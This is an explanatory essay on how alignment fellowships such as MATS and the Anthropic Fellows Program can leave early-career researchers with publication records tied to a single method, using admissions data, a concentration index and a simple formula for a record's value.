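# Early-career alignment researchers whose publication records depend on one method

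## Fellowships, streams and what a one-method record is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes work on training, tests that try to provoke bad behavior, and studies of a model's internals to learn how it arrives at its answers. People from outside the field most often enter it through a fellowship, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A fellowship is a paid program of some months in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. The fellow usually joins the mentor's existing line of work, learns its technique, and leaves as the author or co-author of one paper. After two or three such papers, a young researcher's publication list may rest on a single technique, and their prospects then depend on how well that technique does.

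The field grew up largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it began with the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and most academics considered it fringe until quite recently. Non-profits and AI companies therefore set up their own training, often with money from a small circle of donors. Fellowships last three or four months, whereas a doctoral student has years to try a technique, drop it and learn another.

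### The main fellowships in late 2026

The best-known programs are those of MATS (short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London) and of two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have published these terms:

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | up to $16,000 a month in technical streams |
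| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week (2026 rate) | about $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (pilot) | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | monthly stipend, no amount in the announcement | computing support and API credits |

MATS has grown quickly, and in autumn 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Its first full-scale cohort, *Summer 2022*, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *Summer 2025* had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the plan for *Summer 2026* was 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor has fallen from more than four to a little over one. With more mentors, the program covers more techniques, but each fellow still sees only those of one or a few mentors. Fellows can also apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts more than 80% of those who apply. The extension is long enough for a second paper, often with the same mentor.

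The programs measure their success mainly in papers, citations and jobs. MATS counts 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and more than 17,000 citations, and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It also reports an organizational h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. The announcement for its summer 2026 cohort listed 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. Citations have more than doubled since then, but there is still only about one paper for every three people. Several fellows often share a paper, so more than a third have published. Even so, a typical fellow leaves the program with too few papers to make up a body of work.

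Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It reports that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. In its January 2026 posting, it gave higher figures: over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The difference may not reflect a real decline, because the newer figures cover published work and accepted jobs rather than papers and offers, and some recent fellows are probably still writing up their work. Anthropic has expected papers since the program began, when it aimed for every fellow in the first cohort to produce one as first or joint first author.

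OpenAI's program is a pilot in its first run and has no results yet. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". This is a slightly broader idea of success than a paper alone, because a benchmark or dataset may outlast the technique its author had in mind when building it. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors but have no access to the company's internal systems.

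Smaller programs follow a similar pattern. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, in which small teams take a project from idea to publication, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months, according to cleverhack. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors' projects, listed 137 of them in spring 2026. The MATS Residency, by contrast, supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, and MATS expects them to bring or build their own agendas.

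Few fellows do a second fellowship, where they might learn a second technique. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships and found that 11.1% had done another fellowship afterwards. For MATS the figure was 6.9%. About 80% still worked in AI safety, by a quick count that Clay calls directional. The data come from LinkedIn, where people tend to leave out their less prestigious programs, so the true share with a second fellowship could be somewhat higher.

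None of these figures includes projects that ended in a negative result, meaning a finding that a technique does not do what people hoped, or does it no better than a simpler one. Fellows know that papers matter. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that publication record was an obstacle for over 60% of its scholars at the end of the program.

### Questions, agendas and methods

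MATS divides its work into tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research or governance, and divides each track into streams. In a stream, fellows work with one or a few mentors on a shared agenda. Streams differ in how much freedom fellows have to choose their projects. In the *OpenAI Safety Team* stream, most fellows work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research. In a stream on scheming, the study of models that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, the mentors set the high-level direction. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to define a project, including ideas the mentor has not thought of. Anthropic's stream covers many research areas, and its fellows may pitch their own projects. Those who stay on usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

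A fellow in a stream takes on a question, an agenda and a method, and each can change without the others. A *question* is something a researcher wants to know, such as whether a model is planning a harmful act without putting the plan into words. An *agenda* is a mentor's or team's set of questions together with its preferred ways of answering them. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had the agenda of understanding neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A *method* is a technique that researchers can apply to many questions, such as the sparse autoencoder.

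That agenda belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. People at AI companies, non-profits and universities work in the subfield, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from all three. Two of its methods will come up often. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true.

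A research question can still matter after a team changes its agenda. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on safety problems and checking progress by experiment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues) explains why. A year later Lindsey announced a comparable shift at Anthropic, toward research that might help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The question about unspoken plans became more urgent under the new priorities, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

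When a team changes agendas, a newcomer's exposure depends more on their method than on the agenda's name. The catalog *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers under sparse coding, the family that includes SAEs, and 3 under pragmatic interpretability. It describes the pragmatic agenda as using lightweight tools, including probing. Someone whose papers all use probes can therefore follow a team from the old agenda to the new one with little loss, while a colleague from the same stream who trained only SAEs may have more to relearn.

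### One-method records and how to measure them

A one-method record is a publication list in which the value of all or most papers depends on the same method working. For example, a paper on a faster way to train SAEs would lose most of its value if SAEs turned out not to work. A paper can also use a method without depending on its success. If probes turned out not to work, a collection of deceptive model answers gathered to train one would still be useful to people who don't use probes. Similarly, a paper showing that SAEs lose to a simpler technique uses SAEs throughout, but its value doesn't depend on them working.

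Once each paper has a method assigned to it, a simple index gives the degree of concentration. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the shares of a researcher's papers that depend on each method. Then

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

where *k* is the number of methods. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. *H* equals 1 when every paper depends on one method, and falls toward 0 as the papers spread over more of them.

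A newcomer with three papers that all depend on one method has *H* = 1² = 1. If one of the three depends on a different method, *H* = (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56. A senior researcher with 30 papers split equally among six methods has *H* = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6, or about 0.17.

*H* is the average share of a researcher's record that fails if the method of a randomly chosen paper fails. The newcomer with two papers on one method and one on another has a two-in-three chance of losing two thirds of the list and a one-in-three chance of losing one third, which again averages 5/9. The senior researcher would lose five papers out of 30.

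A short publication list raises *H* regardless of the researcher's habits. With *n* papers, *H* cannot be below 1/*n*, so a researcher with one paper always has *H* = 1. To compare habits instead of exposure, one can calculate the probability that two *different* papers from the same list depend on the same method. This is 1 for the first newcomer, 0.33 for the second and 0.14 for the senior researcher, so the second newcomer is much closer to the senior researcher than the plain index suggests. But the plain index is more relevant for someone looking for a job, since having few papers is part of the danger.

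*H* also changes more with each new paper when a researcher has few of them. If the newcomer with three papers on one method writes a fourth on something else, *H* drops from 1 to 0.63. A thirty-first paper on a seventh method lowers the senior researcher's *H* only from 0.17 to 0.16. However, a project outside the main method may take up most of a newcomer's fellowship.

The index *H* has several limitations. It does not account for skills that transfer between methods. A fellow who has spent a year on SAEs has also learned to run experiments on large models, handle their internal activity and write up results, and most of that is as useful for probes. It also does not account for methods that can fail together. Two variants of the SAE count as two methods if the categories are fine enough, but a flaw in their shared idea would undermine both. The index gives a much-cited first-author paper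 the same weight as a minor contribution to someone else's. Finally, a reader has to judge whether a method is essential or incidental to each paper, so two people may well compute different values for the same list.

No study appears to have measured how far fellows' records depend on one method. Clay's data on alumni have no breakdown by method. In December 2026 Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp advertise and labeled each with research themes. Garg's data come closer, but they cover the projects on offer rather than the resulting papers, and one theme may contain many methods. MATS as a whole showed some sign of concentration, since after the winter 2023–24 cohort it planned to reduce the large share of interpretability in its research portfolio. Computing *H* for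 a few hundred alumni would take some weeks of reading abstracts.

We therefore have to use indirect evidence to judge whether dependence on one method makes people less likely to report a negative result about it, and whether mentors, programs and funders can make it easier to change methods. The index alone does not show even whether dependence makes reporting less or more likely. When *H* = 1, a negative result about the method lowers the value of everything the researcher has published, which is a reason not to report it. But that researcher may have spent only a year on the method, while a senior researcher who has built a team around it could have far more to lose.

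## How selection and matching tie a newcomer to a method

Most newcomers learn their first method from whichever mentor accepts them, and their previous experience partly determines who that is. MATS is the best example because detailed figures on its admissions are public. Applicants whose earlier work is similar to a mentor's have an advantage at several steps.

### From application to stream

MATS admitted its winter 2027 cohort in three stages. Applicants first chose one or more of seven tracks, described their background, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. Those who advanced then applied to individual streams, answered each stream's questions and ranked the streams by preference. Only applicants in the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, had to take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste before applying to streams.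 In the last stage, mentors reviewed the applications to their own streams, often with interviews and work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS used both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

Knowing the mentor's method helps little with a reasoning or coding test, but it matters more once applicants choose streams. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have credible references and a track record relevant to their chosen stream. Some streams are more specific, such as one that MATS advertised in summer 2026 on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Its mentor hoped for people who had done research before or already knew the subfield's literature and software. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, asked for a strong background in mathematics,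 which a newcomer can bring from another field.

An unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026), generated on 10 May 2026, gives figures on how these steps work in practice. It focuses on the summer 2026 cohort, the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving this to each stream. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, which matches the cohort size and the 4–7% acceptance rate on MATS's own pages. The finer detail is harder to check, and the analysis's text and tables are inconsistent in places.

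In the first stage, a language model compared each application with descriptions of the streams' work and recommended whether to advance it. Mentors later saw these recommendations, which were advisory. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers the applicants who reached mentor review. The model had recommended advancing them in 91% of cases. Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applications with a "strong advance" and 2.1% of those with a "lean advance". This difference may be because the model's assessments of fit were accurate, or because its recommendations influenced the mentors.

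References also favor people already in the field. Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Some of this gap must have other causes, since people with such referees probably have more experience in general. Still, the usual way to get such a referee is to work with an alignment researcher, and MATS advises applicants to join programs such as SPAR first. A newcomer may therefore have a first project, and a first method, before applying to MATS.

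The final match depends a good deal on chance. Applicants who reached mentor review applied to about nine streams each. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 who accepted an offer, 66 got one of their top three choices, including 40 who got their first. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and the remaining 18 joined one they had not listed, often because they had not submitted a list. Someone equally happy to work on probes or SAEs may become an SAE researcher because an SAE mentor ranked them slightly higher than a probe mentor did.

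### The relevance multiplier

Before mentors saw any applications to the empirical track in summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant a single score:

Score = 0.50 × *m* × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

Here *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. Half of *T* is machine learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is mathematics. The multiplier *m* is 1.0 if the applicant has direct experience in the streams they are applying to, 0.85 if their experience is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

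Take an applicant with invented scores of 8 for research skills, 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills, each out of 10. (MATS's real scores run from 0 to 4.) Only the research part changes with the applicant's experience:

| Experience | Research skills | Technical execution | Soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 1.00 × 8 = 4.00 | 2.45 | 1.05 | 7.5 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 0.85 × 8 = 3.40 | 2.45 | 1.05 | 6.9 |
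| Distant | 0.50 × 0.60 × 8 = 2.40 | 2.45 | 1.05 | 5.9 |

The applicant with distant experience would score only 6.5 even with 10 out of 10 for research skills. An applicant with direct experience and the same other scores would need 6 out of 10 for research skills to match that.

The score determined which applicants reached the mentors. Nearly all of the top fifth of empirical applicants did, against 58% of the next fifth and 31% of the middle fifth, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. If the multiplier moved an applicant from the top fifth to the next, a mentor would therefore have been much less likely to read their application.

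When a stream is built around one technique, having used that technique is the most obvious way to earn the full relevance multiplier, though an applicant might also be relevant for having studied the same question with other tools. This gives applicants a reason to stay with what they know. Someone with one SAE paper gets full credit for it by applying to SAE streams, and if they get in, their second paper will probably depend on SAEs too. If they apply to a stream that uses something else, the same paper may count for 15% or 40% less.

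The effect is probably largest in interpretability. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares what different kinds of streams looked for in applicants, using research skills scores after a relevance multiplier. A rise of one standard deviation in that measure multiplied an applicant's odds of being ranked by about 2.2 in interpretability streams, 1.3 in control and oversight streams, and 1.1 in streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. However, the measure doesn't separate skill from relevance, so interpretability mentors may simply have cared more about research skill. They gave even more weight to mathematics, which is useful for many methods.

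MATS does try to attract outsiders. In its winter 2027 announcement, it welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and its admissions page for that cohort has no multiplier, so the formula may have changed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has his own way of selecting people for his large interpretability stream. For summer 2026, he planned to put about 32 applicants through a five-week online program and then keep about 8. This gives applicants who are new to his way of working time to catch up before he chooses, but by then they have also spent five weeks on it.

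### Predicting rankings and predicting research

MATS originally chose the weights and multipliers by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested them by measuring how well the score predicted which applicants at least one mentor would rank. It used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and the MATS score gave 0.67. The analysis also tried multipliers from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience. No combination improved the AUC by more than 0.01, and the paper called the existing multipliers essentially optimal.

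This result measures mentors' preferences. If mentors like applicants who already know their method, a score that rewards such applicants will predict the rankings well, whether or not those applicants do better research. The test also didn't include a score that left distant experience undiscounted. It covered only 480 people who had already reached mentor review, of whom mentors had ranked 65, so nobody knows how mentors would have ranked the people the multiplier had kept out.

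Mentors' ratings of fellows during the program are a better test, though still an imperfect one. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explain no more than about a quarter of the variance in these ratings, although its own table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for three earlier cohorts. Each figure is based on several features and only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is probably due to chance. Most of the variation in ratings must come from things the applications do not capture, such as the project or how well the fellow gets on with the mentor. MATS had no ratings yet for the summer 2026 fellows, so there is no evidence on whether the multiplier selects better researchers.

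MATS used CodeSignal, a commercial test of general programming ability, and over three cohorts the scores predicted admission fairly well (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most people who were admitted had high scores, which makes any remaining relationship hard to detect. The same problem would affect a future test of the multiplier, because MATS will only have ratings for the people it admits.

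There is still a reasonable argument for the multiplier. A fellowship lasts about twelve weeks, and many mentors meet their fellows for only an hour a week. A fellow who already knows the tools can start experiments at once, while one who has to learn them may lose a month. Relevant experience could therefore predict who finishes a paper by the end of the program, even if it does little to predict who will be the better researcher five years later.

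### How MATS chooses mentors and topics

The methods available to prospective fellows depend on which mentors MATS accepts. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to have places for 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for 223 fellows in total. Twelve advisors from non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the prospective mentors, concentrating on those in their own areas. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly in case the advisors were biased as a group.

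In what MATS calls a "chain of trust", its staff choose advisors, the advisors choose mentors, and the mentors choose fellows. This lets MATS support research that its own staff are not expert enough to judge. But people at each stage may prefer work that resembles their own, in which case a fellow's method depends on several earlier choices by people who use similar techniques. A method can also lose its fellowship places quickly if the advisors change their minds.

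The mix of topics at MATS has changed a lot from cohort to cohort. MATS reported that in summer 2023 about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, it reported that interpretability featured in 52% of presentations. A year later MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share and took on more work on evaluations, oversight and control. Interpretability still had a somewhat larger share of that cohort's fellows than of its mentors.

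By summer 2026 interpretability was no longer the largest group in the empirical track. According to the analysis of that cohort, 8 of the 34 empirical streams worked on interpretability, 11 on dangerous capabilities and 13 on control and oversight, with one stream counted in two of these groups. The count leaves out Nanda's stream, which has taken many fellows in the past, so interpretability's share of fellows may be higher than its share of streams. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations.

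A wider range of streams makes MATS less dependent on any one method. If SAEs turn out not to work, the streams on control and biosecurity can continue. The range helps a fellow in an SAE stream much less, because that fellow's first paper depends on SAEs however varied the rest of the cohort is. Fellows share an office and hear about one another's work, which may make it easier to change methods later, but they leave with papers from their own stream.

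### Apprenticeship and deference

The main reason to organize a program in streams is that research is hard to learn alone. Experienced researchers know many things that they would struggle to write down, such as which surprising result is probably a bug and when to give up on an experiment. Newcomers learn these things by working alongside them. Newcomers also tend to choose poor problems when left to themselves, such as ones that are too big for three months or that someone has already solved. In the summer 2023 cohort, 61% of fellows said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. Arthur Conmy, who mentors an interpretability stream, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to execute quickly.

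Critics of fast-growing training programs worry that fellows will defer to their mentors and stop examining the assumptions behind the work, which could leave the field with many people who share a few senior researchers' mistakes. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied on the program's behalf in May 2023. He wrote that MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor sees the field without taking it on trust. One month into the in-person phase, fellows had to submit a plan explaining which threat their project addressed and how it would help. MATS also mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and invited speakers with opposing views. Kidd added that several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

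The switches are the strongest part of Kidd's reply because they show that some fellows acted on a disagreement. But Kidd did not say how many fellows switched, and the rest of his reply describes what MATS does, not its effects. A plan due after a month also comes late, since the fellow has already chosen a project by then and may have spent weeks on it.

Even fellows who don't defer to their mentors can end up dependent on one method. A fellow can argue with the mentor every week, think SAEs are overrated, and still finish the program with a single paper, on SAEs. Independent judgment helps a researcher notice when a method is failing, but they need other papers or skills to keep that discovery from hurting their career.

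The tie also tends to last beyond the first three months. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for roughly 60% of fellows' total time at MATS. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. A fellow who has lost faith in the mentor's method may hesitate to say so shortly before asking for that endorsement. The blind review reduces this risk. The extension can also be a chance to try another method, because MATS expects fellows to work with much more autonomy during it.

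Some streams make fellows less dependent on one method. Most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on more than one project, and some have more than one mentor. In the Anthropic stream, fellows get about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences. Conmy's stream evaluates interpretability techniques, sometimes against *baselines*, the simpler techniques that a new method has to beat. A fair comparison is useful whichever technique performs better.

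### Newcomers with their own agenda

A few programs have asked participants to bring their own ideas. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran Refine, a three-month incubator for people who wanted to develop new approaches to alignment. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from other fields that study intelligent behavior, such as biology and the social sciences, and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. PIBBSS fellows arrive with methods from their own fields and can fall back on them if an alignment project fails, unlike someone who has only ever worked in one stream.

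A researcher who brings their own agenda may be just as dependent on one method as one who joins a mentor's. Someone who invented an approach may be more attached to it than a fellow who learned it from a mentor, and may find no other team willing to hire them to continue it. An SAE researcher at least has colleagues elsewhere who understand the work and can use the same skills. No study appears to have compared the later records of people from the two kinds of program.

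Lack of time is a further obstacle. When MATS launched its Residency for experienced researchers in August 2026, it said that foundational problems often take years of sustained work. A newcomer with twelve weeks has to find a problem, learn the tools and produce something an employer can judge. This is feasible when a mentor supplies the problem and the tools, and in most streams the resulting paper will use the mentor's method.

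## What a first paper is worth when its method loses support

A first paper can help its author get a job even after its method has fallen out of favor. An employer or funder can see from it that the author can finish a project. They can also assess the author's research judgment from the choice of question and the care in the experiments. If the mentor is a co-author or writes a reference, they know that someone experienced backs the author. They also learn that the author knows a particular tool, such as SAEs, and only the value of this last piece of information depends directly on the tool's standing.

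### A formula for a record's value

A simple formula separates the method from the rest:

*V* = *g* + *q* · *m*

*V* is the expected value of a publication record to someone deciding whether to hire or fund the researcher. The general part, *g*, covers finished work, judgment and the mentor's backing. There is a probability *q* that people will still value the method when they read the record, in which case knowledge of it adds a method-specific part, *m*. The record is worth *g* + *m* if the method keeps its support and only *g* if it doesn't, so *V* = *g* + *qm*.

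Take two invented researchers who have each written one SAE paper. Ana designed her own study, and her mentor recommends her strongly, so *g* = 7 and *m* = 3. Ben made a small improvement to the way SAEs are trained, on a project that his mentor had already planned, and the mentor hardly knows him. For Ben, *g* = 3 and *m* = 7. Suppose that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.3:

| Researcher | Value at *q* = 0.9 | Value at *q* = 0.3 | Loss |
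|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 9.7 | 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 | 1.8 (19%) |
| Ben | 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3 | 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1 | 4.2 (45%) |

While SAEs are popular, the two records look almost equally good. Ben's weaker position shows only when support for SAEs drops. The concentration index *H* would not have revealed it either, since *H* is 1 for anyone with a single paper.

In practice *q* varies by reader, since a team that still trains SAEs will value Ben's paper more than a team that has given them up. The general part, *g*, also depends somewhat on the method's reputation. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) described incremental SAE research as a fad that was nearly over, though he still recommended SAEs as a tool for exploring unfamiliar behavior in models. An employer who agrees with him might see a late paper on a minor SAE improvement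 as a sign of poor judgment, which would lower *g* as well as *q*. But Nanda often thinks well of people who publish nuanced negative results, so a careful paper about a method's failure may raise *g*.

A mentor can still vouch for a researcher whose method has lost support. Nanda had worked on some of the SAE papers he criticized, and his former fellows can still ask him for a reference. A mentor whose own reputation depends on the method may be less able to help.

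### What alumni say helped them

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. It received 123 responses and analyzed the 106 from cohorts for which it had application data. MATS warns that the alumni who chose to respond were disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results are best read as an upper bound.

Thirty-two respondents credited improved research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. Six gave other answers. In its written conclusions, MATS describes connections and the résumé as the dominant answers and skill as a less common one, which doesn't match these counts.

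The counts are probably right, since skill also came first in an earlier survey. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) responded. When asked how the program had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned career capital that employers could easily recognize. One alumnus wrote that the skills they had built and a workshop paper led directly to a job in alignment.

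Neither survey separates *g* from *m*. An alumnus who credits technical skill may have learned to run experiments in general, or mostly to train SAEs. One who credits a stronger résumé may mean the MATS name or a paper on a popular method. But connections, references and staff support have little to do with the method, and they make up 58 of the 126 answers in the 2025 survey. Even if every answer about skill or the résumé referred to the method, nearly half of the benefits alumni named would remain after the method failed. This is only a rough guide, because the number of people who mention a benefit does not measure how much it helped them.

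The 2025 survey also covered publications and employment. The table below shows its results alongside MATS's own records of who published after the program, taken from its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* Cohort 5.0 is winter 2023–24, cohort 8.0 is summer 2025, and numbers ending in .1 appear to mark the extensions.

| Cohort | Survey respondents | Said they had published | Said they worked at an AI safety organization | Fellows in MATS's publication records | Published, according to those records |
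|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 26 | 54% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 25 | 76% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 100% | 42 | 62% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 100% | 33 | 94% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 100% | 27 | 70% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 90% | 46 | 80% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 100% | 21 | 48% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 94% | 75 | 63% |
| 9.0 | – | – | – | 87 | 14% |

The rates for recent cohorts are low mostly because their fellows have had less time to publish. When MATS counted, fellows from cohort 9.0 had had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0.

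Taken at face value, the survey suggests that people can get a job in the field without a publication. The percentages imply that 68 of the 106 respondents had published and 101 worked at an AI safety organization, so at least 33 of the 38 without a publication had such a job. However, the employment figures look too high. MATS's written conclusions give a range of 50–80% or more, while the table shows 83–100%. In the same data, everyone from cohort 8.1 worked at a leading AI company, although many of them were probably still in the program. Some respondents may have counted the fellowship itself, or their mentor's employer, as their workplace.

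MATS's figures for all its alumni are more reliable but inconclusive. About 73% of fellows from cohorts 5.0 to 7.1 had published, and 75% of earlier alumni work in the field. Those who published and those with jobs could be mostly the same people, or many of those with jobs could have no paper.

### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Employers learned more from this than from credentials, interviews "or even publications". Senior researchers have little time to supervise new staff, so a bad hire is a serious problem. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in this conclusion, because its program gives fellows this kind of reference.

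Some organizations told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only works well under close supervision. Ben's mentor planned the project, so an employer can't tell from the paper how much of the judgment was Ben's. A detailed reference from the mentor could answer that question, and it would be just as informative if the paper had used another method.

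Employers of technical researchers mainly wanted people with research taste, meaning they could pick promising directions and plan and prioritize work without constant guidance. They also wanted people who could find their way around large codebases and communicate well across teams. The skill closest to a specific method was expertise in evaluating language models, which can help outsiders get research roles at AI companies. But evaluation includes many techniques, so someone who knows it is less exposed to one method losing support than someone who knows only SAEs.

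Nanda gives papers more weight in his account of hiring in interpretability. He describes hiring as a bet made with little information, so managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. Public research is the best such evidence, and if it is good enough, managers may use interviews only to check for serious problems. References matter too, but only from people the manager knows and trusts, because ordinary references are often inflated.

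Ryan Kidd of MATS said in January 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that candidates need an excellent paper or other product, sufficient technical ability, and references from trusted people. He added that having been at MATS looks good on a résumé but is often not enough without a strong piece of work.

These accounts differ on whether papers or references matter more, possibly because they matter at different stages. A stranger to the team needs a paper to get an employer's attention, and a reference then helps the employer choose among people who all have papers. Someone who has already worked with the team may not need the paper. The employer's decision doesn't depend mainly on whether the candidate knows a particular technique in any of these accounts.

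MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined whether fellows in cohort 9.0 with a referee from an AI safety organization, who have an advantage in admission, also did better work. Their mentors rated them 7.65 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the others. But the type of referee did not improve the prediction once the analysis included application review scores. This is weak evidence because it covers only 86 fellows, and it concerns the references people bring to a fellowship. A mentor who has just spent three months with a fellow probably knows more about that fellow's work.

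Knowledge of a method may count for less as AI systems improve. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, and research taste and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. If an AI agent can train an SAE or a probe on request, knowing how to do it adds less to a researcher's record, so *m* could shrink even for methods that keep their support.

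### The need to have a paper

At the end of the program, over 60% of the winter 2023–24 fellows named publication record as an obstacle, making it the most common one, according to MATS. One fellow also mentioned the difficulty of getting past the résumé screen at AI companies.

Even so, fewer fellows named this obstacle at the end of the program than at the start, whereas in the previous cohort the number had risen. MATS thought the newer fellows had focused more on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly" or doing work they couldn't publish. If MATS is right, fellows who stick with one project feel better prepared for a career, and for most of them that will also mean sticking with one method.

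A good paper may still not be enough for the most competitive jobs. Mentors in the same program assessed what 56 of the fellows could probably achieve within a year. They thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team.

The assumption that a fellowship must end in a paper also came up in an online discussion of the Anthropic Fellows Program. A critic objected that two papers from a recent round were not mainly about safety. In one, the researchers found that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. Someone defending the program replied that research often ends up somewhere unplanned, and asked whether fellows who had spent months on that project should simply not publish, "having nothing to show for their fellowship". Another participant said they did not necessarily expect junior people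 who wanted a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of a few people's comments and the dispute was about a paper's topic, not its method. But the person defending the program assumed that a fellow without a publication would leave with nothing. In the formula, a fellow who doesn't publish loses most of the visible evidence for *g* along with *m*. They may have learned a lot and impressed their mentor, but an employer outside the mentor's circle can't see either.

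Researchers who already have a paper seem more likely to publish again. MATS found that in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows published after the program. This may be because able researchers keep publishing, or because a first paper brings collaborators and a place on the next project. If the second explanation is right, a fellow who misses out on a first paper could fall further behind over time.

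### How much depends on the method

For someone applying to join a research team, the method probably accounts for the smaller part of a first paper's value. Employers say they care most about research judgment, the ability to get work done and recommendations from people they trust, and an applicant can still have all three after a method loses support. Most fellows with a good paper and a supportive mentor are therefore likely to be closer to Ana's position than to Ben's. For jobs outside technical research, the method may hardly matter. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a 2026 survey by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, several respondents said that people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience could get enough background in AI for such roles from a short course or fellowship.

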